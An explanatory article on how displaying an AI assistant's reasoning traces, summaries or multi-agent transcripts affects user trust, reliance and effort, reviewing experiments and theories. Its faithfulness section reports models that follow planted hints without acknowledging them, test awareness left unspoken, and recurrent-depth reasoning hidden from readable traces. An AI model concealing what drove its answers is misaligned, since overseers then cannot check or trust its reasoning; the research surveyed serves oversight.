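# Showing an AI Assistant's Deliberation: Effects on Trust, Understanding and Effort

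## What "showing the deliberation" means and how its effects are measured

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Nearly all of today's assistants run on large language models, which generate text a fragment at a time. Many of these models produce rough working before the answer, including calculations, revisions and abandoned attempts. Some systems also have several copies of a model criticise one another's drafts. Designers must decide how much of this deliberation the user sees. Their decision can change how much people trust the assistant and how much effort an answer takes to use, and it may change whether people notice that an answer is wrong.

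### One answer in six displays

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave participants a problem from an Indian engineering entrance examination. The task was to find the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) between −π/2 and π/2, choosing among four options. The model chose the correct option, A (π²/4 − 2). An assistant could present that answer to a user in at least six ways.

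The plainest display shows only the answer, the letter A. Adding a "thinking" indicator, such as a pulsing label or a count of seconds, shows the user that the program is busy but not what it is doing. A reasoning summary, which is what the largest developers mostly show, is a shortened rewriting of the model's working. For this problem, the summary fills two short paragraphs. It names a symmetry property that simplifies the integral, then goes straight to the result with the words "After performing the necessary calculations". It includes none of those calculations, so a reader cannot check them.

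The full reasoning trace, the text that the model generated before its answer, contains all of these and is many times longer. It includes, in order, the symmetry property, a doubt about whether the property always holds, a second derivation, line-by-line integration by parts, and several sentences about how to format the letter A. A post-hoc explanation starts from the answer and justifies it. For this problem, it is a tidy derivation that contains no doubts and ends by matching the result to option A.

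The sixth display is a transcript of multi-agent deliberation, in which several model instances propose, criticise and revise answers. In an invented example for this problem, one instance proposes A. Another objects that the draft lacks the factor of one half required by the symmetry property. The first replies that half the integral over the whole interval equals the integral over its right half, because x² cos x is an even function. A third instance accepts the reply and reports A.

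Because the answer is A under every display, if users accept it more readily under one of them, the display is responsible. Products don't separate the effect of the display from the quality of the answer as clearly. Generating a trace tends to improve a model's answers whether or not anybody reads it, so a developer can get better answers and still hide the trace.

### Where the text comes from

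A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. Writing out intermediate steps can help because the model can use each partial result to compute what follows. An early way to elicit such steps, chain-of-thought prompting, could be as simple as adding an instruction to think step by step. A reasoning model produces them without being prompted because its developers have trained it to, typically by rewarding attempts that end in a correct answer. The software separates these steps, called the trace, from the answer, so the interface can show the trace, collapse it or leave it out. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the trace from the "reasoning representation", the form in which a user sees it. Neither term implies that the text reports what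 actually produced the answer.

Summaries and post-hoc explanations have to be generated separately, often by a different model. In the study by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 solved the problems and produced the reasoning traces. GPT-4o-mini was given each trace and asked to summarise it in under 250 words. DeepSeek V3 was given the question and R1's answer, but not the trace, and was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. In a variant, V3 was asked to give reasons both for and against the answer.

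In a multi-agent system, an "agent" is usually a model instance with its own instructions, such as to solve the problem, look for errors or judge the answers. The instances may all be the same model. Ordinary software sends the question to several instances, collects a draft from each, and pastes the drafts into the inputs of the other instances with a request for criticism. It then sends the criticisms back to the drafters for revision. After a set number of rounds, or once the drafts agree, the software takes a vote or has one more instance read the whole exchange and write the answer. Only text passes between the instances, so a transcript can record the exchange completely, though it may omit any private trace an instance generated.

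Some methods look similar but involve no exchange. In self-consistency, which Lim and colleagues catalogue, a single model produces several independent chains of reasoning and the software keeps the answer that most of them reach. In Self-Refine, one model criticises and revises its own draft. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) showed people advice from one, three or five AI advisers, one after another, and the advisers never read each other's advice. Experiments of that kind can show how people respond to agreement and disagreement among advisers, but not how they respond to watching an argument.

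### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a person does with the advice. Trust may not lead to action, so asking people whether they trust an assistant is not enough to establish whether they rely on it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) follows research on automation in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. In its example, a bank customer may distrust an adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and acting on that party's advice.

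In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = .425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. Participants tended to report more reliance on the AI if they used its explanations in their decisions, and less if they used the underlying evidence. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that subjective ratings such as trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI when they should.

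Accuracy is also a separate measure, and the word covers both the assistant's answers and the user's final decisions. A user who already knew the answer can decide correctly without relying on the assistant. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly points out that measuring agreement, or how often people end up with the AI's answer, does not distinguish those who followed the AI from those who would have given the same answer anyway.

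Designers should therefore aim for appropriate reliance, which is narrower than trust. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition: people agree with the AI when it is correct and disagree when it is incorrect. Calibrated trust is the matching attitude, in which people trust the assistant more when it is right and less when it is wrong. A display that raises trust equally in right and wrong answers leads people to accept more of both.

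Schemmer and colleagues themselves raise an objection to this. If an assistant's errors are random, with no pattern that a person could detect, the best policy is to always follow the assistant when it outperforms the person on average, and never when it does worse. Trusting every answer equally would then be sensible. But users would then need only a statement of the assistant's accuracy, and showing the reasoning would just give them more to read. Displaying reasoning can guard against error only if users can tell from it, at least sometimes, that something has gone wrong.

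### Measuring acceptance

Suppose users see a series of answers and accept or reject each one. Three proportions describe what they do:

- Acceptance of right answers = right answers accepted ÷ all right answers shown.
- Acceptance of wrong answers = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers shown.
- False trust rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted.

The main measure in Palod and colleagues' study is the false trust rate, the share of the answers a person believed that were false. It matches a practical worry, but it varies with the assistant's accuracy. Someone who accepts everything from an assistant that errs one time in ten has a false trust rate of 10% without having judged anything. For this reason, each participant in the study saw four right answers and four wrong ones. The rate can also be low because a person rejects almost everything, so it needs to be read alongside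 the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

In a hypothetical example, a user sees 20 answers without reasoning, 10 of them right, and then a comparable set with reasoning.

| | Answer only | Reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 8 of 10 (80%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 of 10 (60%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| False trust rate | 6 of 14 (43%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
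| Correct verdicts overall | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

Showing the reasoning raised the user's acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 20 points. The gap between the two rates is still 20 points, so the user is no better at telling right from wrong. The first row alone would suggest an improvement, because the user now accepts every right answer. But the user also accepts two more wrong answers, which offset the two extra right ones and leave the number of correct verdicts unchanged.

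The gains and losses cancel because half the answers were wrong. If the same acceptance rates applied to 100 answers of which 90 were right, correct verdicts would rise from 76 to 92, while the false trust rate would go from about 7.7% to 8.2%. The user would be no more discerning, but accepting more answers produces more correct verdicts when most answers are right. Whether that is a net benefit depends on how much harm the two additional accepted errors do. An experiment that sets the assistant's accuracy at 50% is therefore good for measuring discernment but poor for predicting the net benefit of a display in daily use.

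*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment on advice that an AI system derived from several kinds of data. Adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The effect of the explanations on whether participants followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. Participants overrode incorrect advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as a sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

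### Measuring changes of mind

Acceptance rates leave out what the user would have answered alone. To recover it, many experiments have people answer, show them the advice, and let them answer again. With each of the three steps either right or wrong there are eight possible sequences, which Raees and Papangelis set out in full. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the user's first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong, on the ground that nobody can say who relied on whom. From the remaining four they build two measures:

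- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the user switches from a wrong answer to correct advice ÷ all cases in which the user starts wrong and the advice is correct.
- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the user keeps a correct answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the user starts correct and the advice is wrong.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfectly discerning user would score 1 on each. Looser measures are also common. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user moves to the system's answer. Neither accounts for whether the system was right. For panels of several advisers, Tsuchiya and Baba count the majority's recommendation as the advice.

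Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. For one group, the interface also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. Without highlights, people who had first answered wrongly switched to correct advice in 29.6% of cases, and people who had first answered correctly kept their answer against wrong advice in 71.9%. With highlights, these rates were 38.9% and 69.5%. The rise in switching was at the usual threshold of significance (p = .05), and the small fall in keeping correct answers was not significant. Average trust barely differed, at 4.45 without highlights and 4.40 with them on a seven-point scale, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour.

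Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous. People who kept correct answers against wrong advice 71.9% of the time gave them up 28.1% of the time, almost exactly as often as they gave up wrong answers for correct advice. They mostly kept their first answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applies these measures to advice from language models, divides the rate of switching to correct advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means people did not distinguish correct advice from wrong advice. On the hotel-review averages, the ratio is about 1.05 without highlights and 1.27 with them, which suggests that the highlights helped somewhat but that people distinguished very little without them.

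### Measuring effort

Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task and its presentation demand. It is harder to observe than a changed answer, so researchers mostly ask people to report it. They usually use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. Respondents rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. In the full procedure, they also see all 15 pairs of scales and pick the scale in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight, and the overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

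Many studies skip the pairwise comparisons and use the plain average of the six ratings, called the raw score. This can change the result considerably. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) had seven people complete the full procedure after a chart-reading task. The same ratings gave a raw average of 51.8 and a weighted average of 65.3. Seven people are too few to show which version is better, but the gap shows that a raw score from one experiment is not directly comparable with a weighted score from another. Respondents can also misread the performance scale, because it runs from good to poor while the others run from low to high.

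Time on task, the interval from seeing the question to giving a decision, is easy to record but difficult to interpret. A user who spends an extra minute on a reasoning trace may be checking it or may be confused by it, and a quick decision may come from a clear display or from not reading. Time on task also doesn't measure felt effort. When Pahr and Di Bartolomeo asked people to rate the workload of filling in the questionnaire itself, the full version took a median of 156 seconds and the short one 81, yet time pressure contributed little to the reported load of either. The clearest difference was in frustration, with a median of 70 against 40.

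## Why visible reasoning could inform, persuade or tire a reader

Measures of reliance can show that a display changed what people did, but not why. Several theories offer explanations, most of them older than language models. Some predict that a given trace will raise trust and others predict that it will lower it, so experiments can help decide between them.

### Reasoning as something to check

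The argument for showing reasoning is that a reader can check it. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The paper's main example is a maze. Someone told only that the AI has found a way out must either believe it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. The paper compares the route to the certificate of an NP-complete problem, which can be checked quickly even though finding a solution probably takes exponential time.

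The integral that Palod and colleagues used is also easier to check than to solve. Finding a function whose derivative is x² cos x takes two rounds of integration by parts, but confirming that x² sin x + 2x cos x − 2 sin x works takes one line of differentiation. A reader who knows some calculus can check this function if the display includes it, but the summary left it out.

Even a clear route through a maze answers only some questions. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit, and a route to one of three exits doesn't show which is nearest. The paper also argues that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. A reader can check a justification that the model composed afterwards, while a complete list of the model's numerical weights may be faithful but useless to the reader.

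The paper supports this with a table of 29 experimental tasks. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21, the explanation did not allow verification, and working together had no such advantage. The other three were ambiguous because a recommendation with only a confidence score worked as well as the explanation. The pattern is striking, but the paper sorted the explanations after the results were known, so the table is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction would be.

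Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) made such predictions in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In their account, people weigh the effort of solving a problem or checking the AI's answer against going along with the AI, which takes no effort. In an invented example, a right answer is worth 100 points, solving the problem takes effort equal to 30 points, and the AI errs one time in five. When the AI is wrong, a user who checks its answer always catches the error and then solves the problem.

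- Relying on the AI is worth 80 points on average.
- Solving alone is worth 70.
- Checking is worth 94 minus the cost of the check.

Checking is therefore better than solving if it takes less than 24 points of effort, but better than relying on the AI without checking only if it takes less than 14, so a check can be easier than solving and still not be worthwhile. If the AI erred only one time in fifty, a check would have to take less than 1.4 points, so reading the reasoning becomes less worthwhile as assistants improve. If a problem took only 10 points of effort to solve, then at the original error rate people would do better to solve it themselves than to rely on the AI, and an explanation would have little overreliance to reduce.

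Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes that had four possible exits and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In a study of 340 people, highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, but made no measurable difference in the small and medium ones, although the researchers had expected one in the medium mazes. Describing the route in words ("left, left, up, right") gave no measurable benefit over showing the answer alone. When a change of colour marked where the route had crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

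These results show that people check answers when checking is easy and worthwhile, but not that a reasoning trace makes checking easy. Every wrong answer in the mazes came with a visible fault, whereas a language model's wrong answer may come with plausible steps. A trace is also more like the route described in words than the highlighted line. The account would be in doubt if a trace were shown to shorten checking on hard problems, with a real reward for accuracy, and people still accepted as many wrong answers.

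### Reasoning as persuasion

Readers who do not check the steps still form an opinion of the answer. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, distinguish two ways people form opinions. On the central route, they think through the arguments and compare them with what they already know. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. The central route requires both motivation and ability, and people rely more on cues as either declines. In an experiment reported in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann), the quality of an advertisement's arguments mattered more to students who were highly involved with the product, and the endorser's fame mattered more to those who were less involved.

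Length could be a cue of this kind. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, gave 120 students an interview arguing against environmental preservation. Every version made three arguments with essentially the same content, each either about 80 or about 160 words long. Among students who had earlier listed few facts or experiences on the topic, the longer version moved opinions roughly a point and a half further on a 15-point scale. It had no such effect on better-informed students. This evidence is only suggestive, because the overall test of whether the effect of length depended on knowledge was not significant. Students overall also rated the speaker as more expert when the arguments were longer, so length may raise trust even in people whose opinions it does not change.

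The theory implies that padding an assistant's reasoning trace without adding steps will make uninformed or indifferent users accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. If padding has no effect on those users, they are not using length as a cue. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, found similar levels of agreement with brief and extensive reasoning. This is evidence against length as a cue, but the mere presence of reasoning could still be one.

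Another mechanism is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. *Metacognitive Experiences as Information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that people treat ease as a sign of truth. This is reasonable, because a claim that contradicts itself or the reader's knowledge is harder to follow. But people are poor at noticing where the ease comes from. They are more likely to believe that a town is in Chile if the colours on the screen make the sentence easy to read, and repetition makes them more likely to accept that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, even if they know it is the Pacific. Warnings weaken the effect of repetition only if they come before the claims, which is a reason to doubt that a caution placed beneath a reasoning trace would work.

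The two theories make opposite predictions about the full trace. Its length should persuade a reader who judges by length, but its hesitations and reversals should make the answer feel less true. A smooth post-hoc explanation of the same length should be more persuasive than the trace if fluency matters, but no more persuasive if only length does. The fluency theory would be wrong if making a trace smoother, without changing its content or length, had no effect on how much readers believed the answer.

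Leaving traces rough may not make readers think better. Schwarz and colleagues describe difficulty as a signal that can prompt closer analysis. However, in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled the best-known experiment on this idea with 16 attempts to replicate it and found that hard-to-read type slowed people slightly without helping them solve more problems. Ease may even help. In an experiment with 1,019 people, Fort and Shulman linked an easy preliminary task to greater confidence, and greater confidence to better detection of misinformation. This result does not contradict the fluency account, because the ease came from the earlier task rather than from the claims people were judging.

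The illusion of understanding concerns whether readers think they have grasped an answer, whereas fluency concerns whether the answer seems true. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier findings that a fluent explanation can make people feel they understand more without improving their comprehension, and that people mistake outside information for their own. If these findings apply to displayed reasoning, it should raise people's estimates of their own scores more than it raises the scores. An experiment can refute this prediction by finding that the gap between estimated and actual scores is no wider with reasoning than without it. The theory still allows different predictions about format. Before their experiment, Fernandes and colleagues predicted that summaries would make self-assessment more accurate.

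Placebic explanations are the extreme case, because they have the form of a reason but carry no information. The idea comes from research on requests. In a well-known 1970s experiment, people let a stranger go ahead at a photocopier about as readily for the empty reason "because I have to make copies" as for a real one, provided the stranger had only a few pages. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people a nutrition recommender with real, placebic or no explanations, and concluded in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* that placebic explanations may produce similar levels of trust to real ones.

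With about ten people per group, that result is only a hint, and two other studies suggest the opposite. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, an image-classification study by Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), participants underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether Eurovision songs had won or lost, and fewer of those who saw bogus explanations followed the AI. An empty reason may go unnoticed by people who skim it but put off those who read it closely, as Petty and Cacioppo's two routes would suggest. A clean test would compare a real trace, an equally long but uninformative one, and no trace. If only the real trace raises trust, the placebo account is wrong.

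### Reasoning as a burden

All these mechanisms depend on people being able to get through the text. Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, starts from the premise that people can hold only a few items in mind at once. It divides the load of a task into three parts. Intrinsic load comes from the problem itself and depends on how many elements a person must consider together. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented. Germane load is the effort that goes into understanding.

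In the integral problem, the intrinsic load includes relating the symmetry property to the limits of integration. A full trace adds extraneous load because the reader has to work out which derivation the model kept, remember a doubt until a later step resolves it, and skip the sentences about formatting the letter A. This extra load is merely annoying when the problem is easy and the reader has capacity to spare. When the problem is hard, it should use capacity the reader needs for checking, so reported workload should rise and accuracy should fall.

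An experimenter could test whether abandoned attempts are extraneous by deleting them and keeping every valid step. If they are, workload should fall, and people should judge answers to hard problems better. If people instead become worse at spotting wrong answers, the attempts were useful, perhaps because they showed where the model was unsure. The experimenter has to decide beforehand which material is extraneous. Otherwise they could explain any result by calling extra effort germane when people do well and extraneous when they do badly.

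A high workload score is not evidence of careful reading. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a text interrupted by distracting labels, which would take more effort to read but leave people less able to evaluate its arguments. Overload can also make readers easier to persuade, because those who can't follow the steps have to rely on cues other than the arguments. A trace might therefore both tire readers and increase their trust.

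### Agreement and dissent among several agents

A transcript of several agents also shows who agrees with whom. People tend to treat others' agreement as evidence, which is called social proof and is often sensible. If three advisers each independently err 20% of the time, all three will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, all three could be wrong up to 20% of the time. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, warn that users may mistake agreement among agents for independent confirmation.

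People can also conform without any real doubt about the right answer. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People gave the actors' answer about a third of the time, although almost nobody made the mistake alone. A single actor who answered correctly cut that rate by roughly three-quarters. Conformity also fell when people could write their answers privately, which suggests that some of it came from reluctance to stand out. A user reading a transcript alone has less reason for embarrassment, so Asch's figures probably overstate how much software agents would sway that user through social pressure. The agents' agreement should still influence the user by appearing to be evidence.

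If social proof influences users, they will accept a conclusion more often when several agents agree on it than when one agent gives the same arguments, whether or not the conclusion is right. Telling users that the agents are copies of one model should then shrink the effect. If users accept the conclusion equally often in both cases, they are responding to the arguments.

In research on minority influence, which the psychologist Serge Moscovici pioneered, majorities tend to win quick public compliance, while a minority that holds its position consistently can lead people to re-examine the question and change their minds privately. One dissenting agent should therefore slow users down and make them less ready to accept the majority's answer. But a dissenter may be wrong, so the objection should improve users' decisions only if they can judge it. If users take longer without getting better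 at telling right answers from wrong, the extra effort is wasted.

### The predictions side by side

In the table, accuracy means how well users tell right answers from wrong ones, except in the social proof row, where it means how often they end up with the right answer.

| Theory | Trust | Accuracy | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit account of verification | Depends on what the check finds | Rises on hard problems if checking is cheap | Less than solving alone, more than accepting unread |
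| Elaboration likelihood | Rises with length among readers who do not scrutinise | Rises only among readers who do scrutinise | Low when readers go by cues |
| Processing fluency | Rises with smooth text, falls with halting text | No gain from smoothness alone | Smooth text feels easier |
| Illusion of understanding | Readers grow more confident in themselves | Lags behind self-rated performance | Checking stops too soon |
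| Placebic explanations | Rises even if the text is empty | No gain | Little change |
| Cognitive load | No direct prediction | Falls when a cluttered trace accompanies a hard problem | Rises with clutter |
| Social proof and conformity | Rises with unanimity | Rises only if the majority is usually right | Falls |
| Minority influence | Falls for the majority's answer | Rises if users can judge the objection | Rises |

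## Whether the displayed reasoning reflects how the answer was reached

Even a careful reader can learn how a model reached its answer only if the displayed text reports it, and researchers can test whether it does without studying readers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes unfaithfulness as a shortcut. A model still has access to the whole question when it gives its answer, so something in the question can affect the answer without passing through the written steps, even though those steps may look plausible.

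### The hint test

To find out whether traces report such shortcuts, researchers create one on purpose. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again, this time with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
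4. The faithfulness rate is the share of those cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint.

The third step matters because a trace can fairly omit a hint that did not affect the answer.

Young reports that a 2025 study at Anthropic, which used six kinds of hint, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In Young's test of 12 models with downloadable weights, hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure, so the higher rates don't show that models have become more likely to acknowledge hints. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference.

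The rate also depends heavily on how researchers score the traces. Young's main judge, another language model, looked for signs that the answer depended on the hint. An alternative method accepted any trace containing a keyword such as "professor" and sent only the rest to a panel of judges. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% with the main judge and 97.3% with the keyword method. Many traces probably mentioned the professor but then presented the answer as the product of independent reasoning. Someone reading such a trace would learn about the hint but not that it had determined the answer.

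Users who see only the answer learn much less about how it was reached. In a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, although final answers are short and omit most of the working anyway. The gap is still a good reason to show users the traces.

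Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the models were told only to think step by step, their reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. That figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 25% and 39%, because it includes trials in which the hint didn't change the answer. In one trial, a question about the meaning of GDP included a tag marking a wrong option as verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly without mentioning the tag, which is hardly a failure to report what produced the answer.

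When Mehta asked the models afterwards, they replied in 99.4% of these trials that they had noticed the hint. Mehta concludes that they deliberately left it out, but the evidence is too weak for that. In a separate test, Mehta told models to look for hints, and they reported finding some in 68.2% of questions that contained none. The paper's totals also conflict, because it lists 317 cases in which a model followed a hint, did not mention it and later denied noticing it, while the reported confirmation rates allow only about 33 denials. A more useful result is that requiring disclosure reduced accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and increased how often models chose the hinted option from 29.5% to 53.2% of trials.

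A hint test works only on models that follow hints, so it becomes less informative as models learn to ignore them. Other evidence comes from Anthropic's report that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, shows significant awareness of being tested but does not always put this awareness into words.

Researchers can also edit the trace and see whether the answer changes. For the integral from the engineering examination, they might replace the correct antiderivative with a wrong one and let the model continue. If it still chose option A, the written derivation probably had little effect on the choice. Young cites earlier tests of this kind on Claude models, in which the answer's dependence on the written steps varied substantially across tasks, so no single percentage can describe how faithful a model's traces are.

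### What a summary leaves out

Most users of the largest assistants see a summary of the reasoning trace, so information can be missing from the trace itself or lost in the summary. If a hint changed 100 answers, the traces mentioned it in 80 cases, and the summariser kept half of those mentions, readers would learn of the hint in only 40 cases.

Doubts and abandoned attempts can be informative, but a summariser may well cut them because they take up space and don't lead to the answer. The summary for the integral problem kept the symmetry property but dropped the model's doubt about it, so readers could not know to check that step. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the summaries displayed for Claude models were roughly a fifth as long as the underlying reasoning, and that one summary of a mathematical solution kept only remarks about the answer's format.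 Because traces are repetitive, a summary of that length may keep much more than a fifth of the content, but a reader who has only the summary can't tell whether the cuts were harmless or serious.

A summary may also add events that didn't happen, such as a consensus that the agents never reached. A post-hoc explanation reflects how the answer was reached even less directly. If its writer never saw the trace, as in Palod and colleagues' study, it can match the original reasoning only by coincidence.

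### Reasoning outside readable text

Even a complete trace omits the computation between one word and the next. A model passes its input through a stack of layers, each performing a round of arithmetic. The number of layers, called the depth, limits how much the model can work out before it writes the next word. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the trace to a scratchpad, and much of the model's working appears there because the model needs it for the next step.

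A technique called recurrent depth reduces that need. The model runs its input through the same layers several times before it produces the next word, so it can do more of the work in numbers that people cannot read. In September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI had used a technique of this kind in its forthcoming model Astra, and that such models would reveal less of their thinking. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible (Kahn, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also stated that Astra's computation was less than twice as deep as that of GPT-4, the company's leading model of 2023 (凤凰网, *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议*, 2026, in Chinese).

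Doubling the depth would be a modest change, which suggests that Astra still has to write out much of its working. But depth only limits what a model can do between words. A hint test or an edited trace would be better evidence of how much the trace leaves out. Several of the experts Kahn cites worry less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. If that happens, traces could become shorter and more pleasant to read while containing less of the reasoning.

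### Whether a discussion among agents changes the answer

A transcript can record every message between several agents, but their discussion may not have affected the answers. If a vote before the discussion would have given the same answers, the transcript only makes a vote look like deliberation.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, gave seven benchmarks to groups of five identical agents. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, a vote without discussion 76.9%, and the best of nine forms of debate 73.8%. The vote's lead over debate came from an arithmetic test, and on the other six benchmarks both averaged about 73%. Voting could account for nearly all of debate's gain over a single agent.

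Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent holds a tally for every possible answer and adds its peers' answers to the tally. Suppose there are two possible answers, and an agent's tally is 6 for the right one and 4 for the wrong one, a 60% belief in the right answer. A peer with the same belief gives the right answer 60% of the time, which moves the agent to 7/11, and the wrong answer 40% of the time, which moves it to 6/11. The expected belief afterwards is

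0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6,

exactly what it was before. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Individual discussions drift towards the truth or away from it, but on average they go nowhere. A majority vote among five independent agents of this kind would be right about 68% of the time.

The calculation assumes that agents count answers without weighing the arguments for them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a rival theorem, under which discussion helps if at least one message strongly supports the truth. Logic puzzles are a good test of this because an agent can check whether a proposed solution is consistent. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, had agents work out every player's role in puzzles where knights tell the truth, knaves lie and spies may do either. In four-player puzzles, the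 agents' vote got every role right 17% of the time before discussion and 69% afterwards. With eight players, accuracy rose from 3% to 36%.

These gains are far too large for the tally model to explain, but they overstate what the agents learned from one another. The initial vote was a poor baseline, since the agents' individual answers averaged 35% accuracy on the four-player puzzles. The discussion also took the agents through the puzzle one player at a time, and a lone agent might have benefited from the same extra steps. Some of the agreement was conformity. When most of the group was wrong, the weakest model corrected itself in only 3.6% of cases, compared with 34.4% for one of the strongest. Reversals of a wrong majority were rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other change of position.

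Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, weigh the answers that discussion corrects against those it makes wrong. In an invented example, a vote gets 70 of 100 questions right. In 15 of the other 30, some agent proposed the right answer but the others outvoted it. If discussion corrects six of those, finds one right answer that nobody had proposed, and gets four wrong that the vote had right, the net gain is three questions. Discussion can therefore change the answers to some questions and still barely change the overall score.

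In tests with Qwen3-4B, ordinary debate averaged 74.8%, and a vote using the same amount of computation averaged 71.6%. About 2.5 points of debate's 3.2-point lead came from a single set of 60 questions on morals. A smaller, older model gained almost nothing from debate. The evidence so far supports discussion on problems where agents can recognise a right answer once one of them proposes it, and gives little reason to expect much from it on other problems.

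A single model's trace can also read like a conversation. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared traces on 8,262 problems. Traces from reasoning models more often included questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint and reconciled conflicts than traces from ordinary models, even when they were similar in length. In a small reasoning model, amplifying an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", raised accuracy on a number game from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

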